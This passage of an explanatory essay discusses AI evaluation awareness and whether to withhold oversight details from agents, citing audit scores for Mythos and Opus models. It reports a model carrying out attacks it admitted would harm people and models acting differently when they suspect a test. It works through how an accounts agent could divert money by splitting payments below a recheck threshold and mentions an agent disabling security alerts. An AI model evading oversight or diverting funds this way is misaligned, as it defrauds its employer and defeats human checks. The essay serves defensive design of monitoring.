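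AI agents don't always act on what they know about their situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Quizzing an agent about its situation is therefore a poor test of how it will behave, whether the fact in question should restrain it or could help it get away with misconduct.

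Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether a model uses its awareness of being tested. For its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% isn't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

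cheema objects that the 43% leaves out the direction and size of the effect. This is a fair complaint. A model that suspects a test might take extra care with a customer's data, or it might attack a stranger because it assumes the stranger isn't real, and both would count. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, permits Claude to suspect a test but encourages it to act as though the consequences may be real. If training achieved that, awareness would matter much less, and companies would have less need to prevent it.

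Højmark and colleagues measure the effect directly by changing a belief and recording what happens to behaviour. A company could run a simpler test on its own agent by giving the monitoring documents to only one of two copies, running the same invoices through both, and comparing the payments. If the copies behaved alike, the documents probably weren't doing much harm, at least on invoices like these.

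### What withholding can achieve

Suppose the finance department rechecks every payment of $1,000 or more and a random 5% of smaller ones, and that a recheck always catches a false payment. If the accounts agent diverted $19,000 in a single payment, the department would catch it. An agent that knew about the threshold could send 20 payments of $950 instead, and would escape detection about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). An agent that also knew which smaller payments the department would recheck could divert the money through the others and escape every time.

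The list of picked payments is clearly worth protecting, because no honest agent needs it, it changes every month, and a model can't have learned it in training. The department could go further and draw the sample only after the payments have gone out, so there is no list for the agent to find beforehand.

Keeping the threshold secret is less dependable. The agent might find it in the finance manual or infer it from which payments are questioned, and $1,000 is easy to guess. Rechecking a random 20% of the small payments would protect better. Even an agent that knew the threshold and the percentage would then have only about a 1% chance of making 20 small payments without any being rechecked (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01).

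It is pointless to hide from a modern model that AI systems have overseers, or that companies test them. Secrecy also doesn't stop an agent from making a mistake in good faith, as the agent that turned off the security alerts did. Software limits on what the agent can do work in both cases, whether or not the model knows about them. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses the software around Claude Code to restrict the files and network connections it can reach, rather than relying on instructions alone.

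Withholding information about oversight hurts an agent's work most when the oversight system is part of the job. An accounts agent can work almost as well without access to the company's folder on AI monitoring, but a coding agent that maintains the company's logging software has to read that software. The company could move the code that monitors its agents into a separate repository and leave it to people or to a tool that does nothing else. The main agent might then miss a connection between the billing module and the logs. The company can test how much worse the agent's work gets, as it would for any other layer of context.
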